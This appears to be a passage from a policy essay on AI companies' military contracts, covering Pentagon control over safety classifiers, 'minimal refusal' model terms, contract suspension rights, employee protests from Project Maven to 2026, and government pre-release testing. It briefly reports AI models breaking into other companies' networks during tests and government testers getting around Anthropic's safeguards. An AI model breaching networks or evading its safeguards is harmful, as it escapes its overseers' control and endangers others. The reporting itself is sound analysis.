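OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios's summary of The Information's report on the leaked terms. If a classifier kept blocking searches of location data and the Pentagon complained, OpenAI could leave the classifier as it is, while Google would apparently have to help loosen it.

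Google's duty has a reasonable purpose, because filters built for the public interfere with legitimate military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for airstrikes, but an air force planner may need that help. Google could have agreed to fix such problems while keeping the final say over filters that protect its red lines. The leaked terms don't appear to distinguish those filters from the rest.

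OpenAI's discretion helps only if the company is willing to use it. The company can loosen a classifier to please the Pentagon without breaking any contract, and outsiders probably would not hear about it.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of the 2025 prototype contract, labelled P00003, which suggests that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse requests. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

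The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the agreement was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, but gave no definite date.

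OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document seemed to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Neither gave The Intercept the final text. The 27 February agreement on classified networks has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted its text.

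OpenAI's denial is specific, and the company would be badly embarrassed if the final contract contradicted it. The lawyer may simply have mixed up the files when first answering. But OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for models that seldom refuse, and removing the phrase doesn't show how often the models now refuse.

Heidy Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. That may be too strong, since a model that very rarely refuses could still refuse to help with a biological weapon. OpenAI has said it is not giving the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off", according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. The redacted section might show which refusals remain.

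### Ending the service

A supplier that can't block a particular forbidden use can threaten to end the contract, but ending it doesn't necessarily end the use. Anthropic can't shut down a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so it would have to go to court or rely on the Pentagon to stop using it. Hegseth's order in February also required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months.

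The customer can't leave quickly either. Staff have to disconnect a model from each system separately, and its replacement needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". This gives the supplier some bargaining power, but unless it cuts off just one unit or one service, using that power means threatening to disrupt everything the military does with the model, including work the supplier approves of.

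### Two cloud contracts in Israel

In August 2025, The Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

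Smith said Microsoft had not read the customer's files. Its investigators had looked at the company's own records, such as accounts and internal messages. They found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company applied them to the unit while continuing other work for the Israeli government.

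Google and Amazon had less freedom under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if a use breaks their terms of service. A company that did so could face financial penalties and a lawsuit. Israeli officials reportedly wanted these terms because they feared that employees or activists would push the companies to withdraw. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work, but that would not restore its right to suspend the service.

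All three companies ran the data centres, so any of them could have switched off an account. They differed mainly in whether their contracts allowed it. Microsoft could apply its ordinary terms to one customer, while Google and Amazon had reportedly signed away that right before any dispute arose. A supplier that wants to keep its limits should therefore check a contract's clauses on suspension as well as those on use.

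However, Microsoft's contract didn't let it see enough of how its customer used its services, and it acted only after journalists told it what to look for. Reporters would find it harder to expose a similar programme on a classified American network, where a source who leaks the details risks prison. Microsoft also had less to fear from its customer than a company selling to the American government would, because Israel's government doesn't regulate Microsoft in the United States and can't bar it from American federal work.

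Microsoft stopped providing the service, but this may not have ended the surveillance, because Microsoft could not prevent another company from providing it. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre soon after the first story and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft's investigators showed that a supplier can learn something useful without reading a customer's secrets. An AI company could ask the Pentagon for similar information, such as how many requests each command sends and how many a classifier flags. Claude Gov already gave every prompt a risk score. If the Pentagon had shared even monthly totals, Anthropic would have had some idea of when to ask questions.

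## When employee protest and internal review have changed decisions

Microsoft learned about the Israeli recordings from journalists, but a company's staff sometimes know about a sensitive contract before journalists do. They can also protest or resign, which raises the cost of breaking a safety commitment (B in the bargaining model). Since 2018, employees at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have tried to stop or limit government contracts. Google gave up one contract in 2018, and OpenAI tightened another in 2026. The other protests had little traceable effect.

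### Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017. The Pentagon wanted software that could pick out objects in drone footage, because it had far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, and neither Google nor the Pentagon could publicise Google's role without the other's agreement.

The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that Google's sales team expected the drone project to bring in $15 million over the first 18 months and eventually $250 million a year. The team also connected the project with JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. In the same emails, Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, worried about what would happen if the media decided that Google was "secretly building AI weapons".

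Word of Project Maven spread inside Google in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, defended the work and told staff it was worth "only" $9 million. Employees wrote to Pichai asking him to pull out of Maven and promise that Google would never "build warfare technology". *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 people had signed the letter by 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers. The count had passed 4,000 by early June. *3,000 Google employees 'sign letter protesting company's work with the Pentagon'* (2018) put Google's workforce at 70,000, so about 6 percent of staff signed.

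About a dozen Google employees resigned in May. Gizmodo (2018) called these the company's first known mass resignations over a business decision. One of the employees said they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google, and losing such recommendations hurts a company that competes for engineers.

On 1 June Greene told her division that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ended in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She also said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Companies rarely admit such a motive, so her remark is good evidence that the protest changed the decision. It doesn't show whether the staff's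 anger or the bad press mattered more, though the staff had caused much of that press.

Google published its AI principles the following week. In October it dropped out of the competition for JEDI, partly because it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit those principles, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*. Google also lacked some of the security clearances it needed, so the principles may have given it a face-saving reason to withdraw from a competition it couldn't win.

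The employees got less than they had asked for. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and the company's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until it expired. Google's new principles still allowed military work, and the company removed the pledge on weapons less than seven years later.

### Who took over the work

Several companies were involved in Project Maven after Google left, although people often say that Palantir replaced Google, as The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) did. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the company's departure. Another company maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended its Maven work.

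Google also kept a small role in the project. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that an unnamed company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Walker said Google's internal ethics review had approved the company.

Anduril, a defence start-up, had won a Maven contract by March 2019, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that either Anduril or Palantir "took over", because public records show that Amazon and Microsoft received at least $50 million for Maven work. Palantir had also started building a prototype for Maven in 2018, before Google's contract ended. Palantir later became the main supplier, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart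 System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025.

Google's exit may have slowed the project for a while. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten civilians in an American drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, arguing that better AI would have prevented the mistake. Nobody can check this, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus, though the software had improved by 2021. Still, refusing military work can also lead to deaths if the technology would have made attacks more accurate.

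### Amazon and Microsoft

In June 2018 Amazon employees asked their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to stop selling the company's facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police and to stop hosting Palantir on Amazon's cloud (Gray, 2018, *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*). More than 450 people had signed the request by October, when an anonymous employee complained that they had received no reply, according to Business Insider. That week Bezos said publicly that the country would "be in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department, according to Packt Hub.

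Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to police in June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial injustice. The ban was initially for one year, but the company extended it indefinitely in May 2021. Employees had helped keep the issue alive, but so had many others. Human Rights Watch (2019) listed petitions with over 150,000 signatures and opposition from dozens of members of Congress and some large shareholders. ACLU (2020), a statement from the civil liberties group that led the outside campaign, noted that Amazon had taken two years to act. The ban also left gaps, and in January 2024 a government inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition, according to Computer Weekly. Amazon and Palantir were still working together that November, when they agreed to supply Claude to defence agencies.

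Microsoft employees protested in February 2019 against a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens headsets for the US Army, which wanted them to increase soldiers' "lethality". Their letter asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce its rules. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* reported just over 50 signatures on the day it appeared, out of more than 130,000 staff. Later reports put the number of signatures at more than 200, then about 250.

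Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied within days that the company would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies", according to Silicon Republic. The contract grew to as much as $22 billion over ten years. Anduril took it over from Microsoft in April 2025, after what Defense One's *With IVAS takeover, Anduril looks to build out human-machine ‘ecosystem’* (2025) described as delays and development problems. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, says the Army no longer plans to produce or field any version of the headset. There is no sign that the protesters influenced either decision.

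### Dismissals over Project Nimbus

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. Google kept the contract. It dismissed 28 people the day after the sit-ins and more the following week. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid put the total at about 50 and said some of those dismissed had not taken part. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed had been involved in disrupting its offices.

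As far as is known, Google had not dismissed anyone for signing the Maven letter. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because occupying an executive's office is more drastic than signing a petition. But an employee considering a protest in 2026 would still have had the dismissals in mind.

### The letters of 2026

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies to keep refusing the two uses that Anthropic had refused. The organisers, who said they were not affiliated with any AI company, argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

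Reports of the number of signatures differ because they came out on different days:

- 26 February, evening: more than 200, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.
- 27 February: more than 450, about half of them anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.
- 28 February: 666, made up of 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).
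- 10 March: nearly 900, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).
- Later: almost 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, which gives no exact date for the count.

Axios put Alphabet, Google's parent company, at nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI at fewer than 10,000. On the 28 February figures, only about 1 percent of OpenAI staff had signed, roughly three times the rate at Alphabet.

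More than 100 of Google's AI staff separately asked Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, for the same red lines, according to The Decoder. Dean was one of more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Writing in a personal capacity, they argued that punishing the company would make the US less competitive in AI. Anthropic later won in one court and lost in the other, and it's unclear whether the brief affected either result. But filing it let senior staff oppose the government's action without first persuading their own managers.

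OpenAI signed its classified deal on 27 February anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over it. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Other staff objected, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI added the stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March. The staff can claim some credit for the change, but probably less than the customers would give them, because OpenAI was also losing business.

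The protest at Google in April went further, with organisers asking Pichai to refuse all classified work and arguing that nobody at Google could see what the Pentagon did with its models there. Reports from around 27 April put the number of signatures between 560 and just over 600, with the highest figure in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). More than 20 signatories were directors or vice presidents. About a third stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

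Google confirmed the deal the next day. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by 4 May, according to a DeepMind researcher cited in Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). But a memo to staff said the company "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

| Protest | Demand | Support | Departures | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
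| Google, Maven, 2018 | Leave the project; never build warfare technology | Over 4,000, including dozens of senior engineers | About 12 resignations | Defended the work, then gave way | Google left in 2019; others carried on |
| Amazon, Rekognition, 2018 | Stop police sales; drop Palantir | Over 450, including senior engineers | None known | No reply to the letter | Police sales stopped in 2020; Palantir stayed |
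| Microsoft, HoloLens, 2019 | Cancel the contract; stop weapons work | About 250 | None known | Refused | Microsoft kept the contract until 2025 |
| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | End the contract | Sit-ins at two offices | About 50 dismissals | Dismissed protesters | Google kept the contract |
| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Refuse the two uses Anthropic refused | Almost 1,000 | Kalinowski, over OpenAI's deal | Altman said he shared the red lines | Both signed; OpenAI tightened its wording |
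| Google, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | About 1,000, including over 20 directors and vice presidents | None known by early May | "Proudly" works with the military | Google signed |

It is too early to judge the last two protests by the standard of the others, because the Rekognition letter also looked like a complete failure after seven months.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in April 2026

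Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers. The DeepMind researcher added that it is harder to push back when companies expect AI to replace staff. The labour market plausibly affects whether protests succeed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon and Microsoft ignored their employees in 2018 and 2019, when engineers were in high demand, and OpenAI made a concession in 2026, when many engineers were not in high demand.

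**Closed forums.** Laura Nolan also said that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. The signature counts are consistent with this. About 6 percent of Google's staff signed in 2018, compared with about 0.5 percent of Alphabet's in 2026, and the DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had never heard of the letter. A public website can partly replace a mailing list, as "We Will Not Be Divided" showed, but it doesn't help people who don't know their employer is negotiating. In 2018 employees had three months between learning about Maven and Greene's announcement, whereas in 2026 the public letter came one day before Google confirmed the deal, and managers may already have decided by then.

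Fear of losing their jobs probably explains why so many people signed anonymously. It may also have kept others from signing at all, though nobody can count them. But anonymity was even more common on the February letter, whose signers included staff from OpenAI, where there had been no dismissals like Google's over Nimbus. Google's dismissals may therefore have added only a little to a more general caution.

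**Larger contracts** are a weaker explanation than they seem. Google's sales team hoped Maven would bring in $250 million a year, while the Pentagon's 2025 award to Google is worth at most $200 million in total. Google also withdrew from JEDI. However, it now has more defence business to protect, including its share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract.

The Pentagon already had other suppliers to turn to in 2018, and Google knew that Amazon had competed for Maven. By April 2026, however, OpenAI and xAI had publicly accepted similar terms. Google's managers could now tell staff that the company was doing what its competitors did, and an engineer who wanted to leave in protest had fewer places to go.

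Google employees may object less to military work than they used to. Even in 2018, the New York Times noted that not everyone at Google shared the views in the Maven letter. The February 2026 letter asked for much less, opposing two uses rather than military work in general. But no survey compares staff opinion in the two years, and the fall in signatures could equally come from fear or ignorance of the deal.

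This list omits the penalty for refusing (P), which may matter most. In 2018 Google could wait for a small contract to expire, and the Pentagon worked with it on an orderly handover. By April 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms. In the bargaining model, P had risen from about zero to a level that could threaten Google's other business with government contractors. A thousand signatures would have had to raise B a great deal to offset that increase.

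### The drone swarm contest

On 11 February 2026, Google told the government it was withdrawing from a Pentagon competition that offered $100 million in prizes for technology to let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's entry, submitted a few weeks earlier, had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision to withdraw followed an internal ethics review (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

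Google's official reason for dropping out of the Pentagon's drone swarm contest was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective" and did not answer questions about the review, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints the Bloomberg report. Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed.

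The ethics review is a more likely explanation than the official one, that Google had nobody to spare. Google had entered only weeks before, and it has far more engineers than most of its competitors. Later stages of the contest also involved "target-related awareness" and following drones from "launch to termination", which comes close to building a weapon. The official reason could still be true, because a company can discover after winning a place that it doesn't have enough staff.

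This episode helps test the explanations for what happened in April. Google withdrew in February even though it had the same staff, closed forums and job market as in April, and even though OpenAI, xAI and Palantir all stayed in the contest. But the Pentagon had not yet punished Anthropic, and by leaving the contest Google gave up only the chance of a prize. Google also left quietly, so the Pentagon had no public challenge to answer.

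The review seems to have focused on what Google itself would build, since the company later gave the Pentagon general access to Gemini on classified networks. In 2019, Google's ethics reviewers had likewise accepted another firm doing Maven work on its cloud. Anthropic applied to the same drone contest after deciding that its entry would not cross its red lines, but it was not selected. Two companies with ethical reviews can therefore disagree about which military work is acceptable. Outsiders can't easily tell which was stricter because neither published its reasoning.

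Unlike a petition, an internal review can stop a project before anyone has signed a contract. But managers choose the reviewers and can overrule them without telling anybody. Microsoft employees complained in 2019 that the company's ethics process was opaque even to them, so they wanted an outside board.

### Whom do the employees speak for?

Google's engineers are not elected, and they are not a representative sample of Americans or even of Google's staff. About 94 percent of the staff did not sign the Maven letter in 2018. Some of them surely disagreed with it, and the people who worked on the drone entry in 2026 wanted to continue. Nadella's reply to the HoloLens letter rests on the point that a few hundred employees who block a contract are overriding a decision by officials who answer to voters.

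Employees can answer that they are not claiming to govern, because an engineer who refuses to build something is deciding only about her own work. That is a good argument for individual refusals, but a weaker one for demanding that the whole company stop, which also binds colleagues and customers who disagree.

A better defence is that employees know things that voters and members of Congress don't. The public learned about Maven only after word had spread inside Google, whose staff had reason to doubt the $9 million figure before leaked emails contradicted it. The HoloLens letter pointed out that many engineers had built the headset thinking it would help surgeons and architects, so Microsoft's offer to let objectors move to other work was little use to people who had not been told about the Army's plans. Google employees argued in their April letter that "our proximity to this technology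 creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter*, 2026).

Classified work weakens this defence, because most of Google's staff can see no more than the public of how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Confidentiality agreements can also stop people from sharing what they know. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter, although Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details of the dangers they had in mind.

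Employees can see how the company changes its own product, which almost nobody else can. If Google loosens a safety filter at the Pentagon's request, or OpenAI retrains a model to refuse less often, the engineers who do the work will know. This is a strong argument for letting them report such changes to a board, a court or Congress, but a much weaker one for letting them veto the contract.

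## What AI companies have gained from working inside government

The inside-influence strategy depends on a government behaving more safely because of who supplies its AI. Showing such influence requires finding a change in the government's rules or conduct that would not have happened with another supplier. A company's engineers can see influence in the other direction, when the company changes its product to suit the government.

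Access is much easier to show than influence. A company has access if officials invite its staff to meetings, read its papers and tell it their plans, but the officials may still do exactly what they had already decided.

Suppose a company warns an air force that its model misidentifies vehicles in heavy dust, and the air force stops using the model in those conditions. The warning makes the customer safer, but if any competent supplier would have given it, it is no reason to prefer a company with strict safety commitments. A change that the customer first resisted is better evidence for preferring such a company, because the customer probably wouldn't have made it anyway.

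### The channels in the 2025 contracts

The agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 gave them plenty of access. According to the contract papers that The Intercept reported on in September 2026, the companies could receive test data based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on the department's AI strategy. Google also agreed to report on how America's adversaries use AI.

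The companies also promised that their experts would forecast what dangers the next models might bring. The stated aim in the contracts is to help the Pentagon "to avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to join officials in tabletop exercises, talking through how they would handle simulated situations. Google, which had dropped its own pledge on weapons five months earlier, was to lead several seminars on responsible AI.

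Meetings like these could make a military more careful. At a tabletop exercise, an engineer might show commanders how a model can invent a plausible location for a target, and the commanders might then insist on a second source. But the contracts show only what the companies agreed to deliver, and there is no public example of a military order or policy that changed because of a seminar or exercise.

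The wording also suggests that the Pentagon mainly wanted help adopting AI. The companies' comments on strategy were supposed "to ensure that AI capabilities can be delivered and scaled", which is different from advising where not to use them. The military's briefings were supposed to inform what the companies develop and release. These briefings let the Pentagon shape its suppliers' products, and a company hoping for more work has good reason to listen.

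All four companies got these provisions, so if Anthropic had stayed out, the Pentagon would still have had briefings from the other three. Anthropic already had these channels when it began arguing with the Pentagon about its two red lines, but the channels didn't help it keep either one in a new contract.

### Companies that judge their own products

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the risk forecasting creates a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that AI companies' forecasts so far offer little evidence and stress "self-beneficial skewed risks", such as an AI arms race. A military that fears an arms race is likely to buy more AI. She also pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests, and doubted that their developers were fit to help build guardrails.

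Her stronger point is that a company has little incentive to volunteer that its product is too unreliable for the job it is being sold to do. Her point about the break-ins is weaker. They show that the companies' precautions failed, but the companies also disclosed the break-ins, and the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask developers how their own models go wrong.

Anthropic did give the Pentagon an unwelcome forecast of this kind when Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. So a supplier can put its judgement ahead of a sale. But Anthropic then lost its access after refusing to drop its limit on that use, and other suppliers may now be more careful about what they forecast. An independent assessor with the same access to the models could give an unwelcome forecast without risking a sale.

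### OpenAI's surveillance wording

On 2 March, OpenAI added a term to its Pentagon contract that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans with purchased data. This is the clearest case of a supplier getting the Pentagon to accept a stricter rule. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman approached Emil Michael to rework the contract after a public backlash. By one account, the Pentagon had refused days earlier to let Anthropic rule out analysis of such data.

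Google's leaked terms from April contain no similar promise, so at least one other supplier seems to have obtained less. That comparison is unusually favourable to OpenAI, but OpenAI had also first signed without the wording. It had to be a party to the contract to amend it, but much of its bargaining power came from critics and from Anthropic's refusal, which had left the Pentagon short of suppliers for its classified networks. A company asking for the same wording now would have less bargaining power, because the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that have agreed to supply those networks.

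There is much less evidence that the Pentagon changed its conduct. One of its officials told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If officials never planned such surveillance, the clause added a rule but didn't change what they did, and if they did plan it, outsiders can't tell whether they stopped.

OpenAI wrote that it had also told the government that week not to designate its rival Anthropic a supply chain risk, and had asked officials to try to resolve the dispute. The Pentagon designated Anthropic anyway, within a week of agreeing terms with OpenAI. Hegseth had already committed himself in public, which made the decision hard to change, but the goodwill from a new deal evidently gave OpenAI little influence over it.

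In the same announcement, OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Pentagon policy and operational staff to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. Nine months later, there is no public sign that it has met. Regular meetings would show only that the companies had access to officials, unless the group persuaded the Pentagon to adopt a limit it had opposed. OpenAI didn't list civil liberties groups or independent researchers among the members, though they would find it easier than suppliers to propose limits that reduce sales.

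### The 2020 ethics principles

Technology executives had helped write the Pentagon's rules on AI several years earlier. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, proposed ethics principles for military AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the board, whose members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook as well as academics. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can turn off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

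The Pentagon kept most of the board's ideas but softened some of the wording. For example, the board wanted the Pentagon to "avoid" unintended bias, and the Pentagon promised to "minimize" it. The principles had some lasting effect, since the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires AI in those weapons to be consistent with them.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the executives. The Pentagon asked for the principles in 2018, soon after thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, and it had good reason to reassure engineers whose help it wanted. The people who refused military work may deserve some of the credit. A board of academics and officers might also have written similar principles. The executives were giving advice rather than negotiating limits on a product, so a company might have had the same influence without selling the military anything.

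Industry's role in drafting the principles is well documented, but there is less evidence of how it affected military conduct. Under the principles, staff should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate, as it does under its weapons directive. The principles also did not stop Hegseth from demanding in January 2026 that models be free of suppliers' usage limits.

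### Detecting nuclear requests

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, had a more concrete result. The agency began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier to tell dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power and medicine. Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests and began running the classifier on conversations with Claude.

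Anthropic would have struggled to build the classifier alone, because much of the knowledge about which questions are dangerous is secret. The agency's experts could describe the warning signs without handing over weapon designs. They could also have worked with another developer, so the result is stronger evidence for cooperation between the agency and AI companies than for Anthropic's involvement in particular. The accuracy figure comes from Anthropic, and preliminary tests can't show how well the classifier handles people who carefully disguise their requests.

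This is a gain for safety because the government helped Anthropic control its own product, but it did not change how the government, as a customer, uses AI. Anthropic could have done this work without supplying Claude for military operations. The two relationships still affect each other, as the nuclear agency's stop-work orders to Anthropic showed.

### Testing before release

Government institutes have also made commercial models safer by testing them. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to give CAISI versions of their models with few or no guardrails, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

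In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. American and British government testers also found ways around Anthropic's safeguards, and the company redesigned part of them in response. The companies might have found these problems later, or hired private testers who did, but the government testers found faults the developers had missed and had no product to sell. Their work partly provides the independent assessment Khlaaf wants, though companies still chose whether to take part.

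CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and companies can work with it without a military contract. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic was among the companies that told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) about their progress in cryptography in 2026. Those conversations began in the summer, after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic.

However, the testing arrangement depends on political support. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes the unit's experts as a trusted resource for AI companies, and cites a June Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the unit. The letter also praises CAISI for comparing Chinese models with American ones, a service that appeals to politicians who have little interest in slowing American companies.

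VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Rejecting or pulling back a model would be a much stronger intervention than voluntary testing. But he doesn't name the models or say what was wrong with them, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers would have held them back anyway.

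The companies may also have commercial reasons to cooperate. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, which were suggesting ideas to keep their federal contracts. If that was their motive, they behaved as resource dependence theory predicts.

### The request to pause cryptography research

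The NSA has asked AI companies to be more cautious about cryptography. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to prove who sent it. The NSA breaks other countries' codes and protects the American government's most sensitive networks, so new ways to attack encryption matter to both jobs.

The New York Times reported on 3 December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and that it wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Two people told Reuters that both companies and Google had paused (The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). They said Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic had been holding off since October.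 VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks.

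The statement neither mentions nor denies a request from the NSA or a pause. It justifies testing models for these abilities as a way to give defenders time, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies thus conceded that the government has a say over disclosure, but not that it should decide whether they do the research. They also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly they told the government or what they stopped doing afterwards.

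In a podcast interview the next day that Reuters quoted, Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results. OpenAI had already accepted that the Pentagon makes operational decisions, but Altman was now also accepting government control over some of the company's own research.

The companies would probably have continued testing without the NSA's request. They had their own reasons to keep dangerous findings secret, but in their statement they presented continued testing as good practice. Days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published separate research on possible attacks against lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. The evidence that the NSA changed the companies' plans is fairly good, since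 several news organisations reported the request, but those reports relied on anonymous sources.

It is less certain whether the pause made anyone safer. VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A pause leaves less to steal, but it could also delay the discovery of weaknesses that defenders need to fix.

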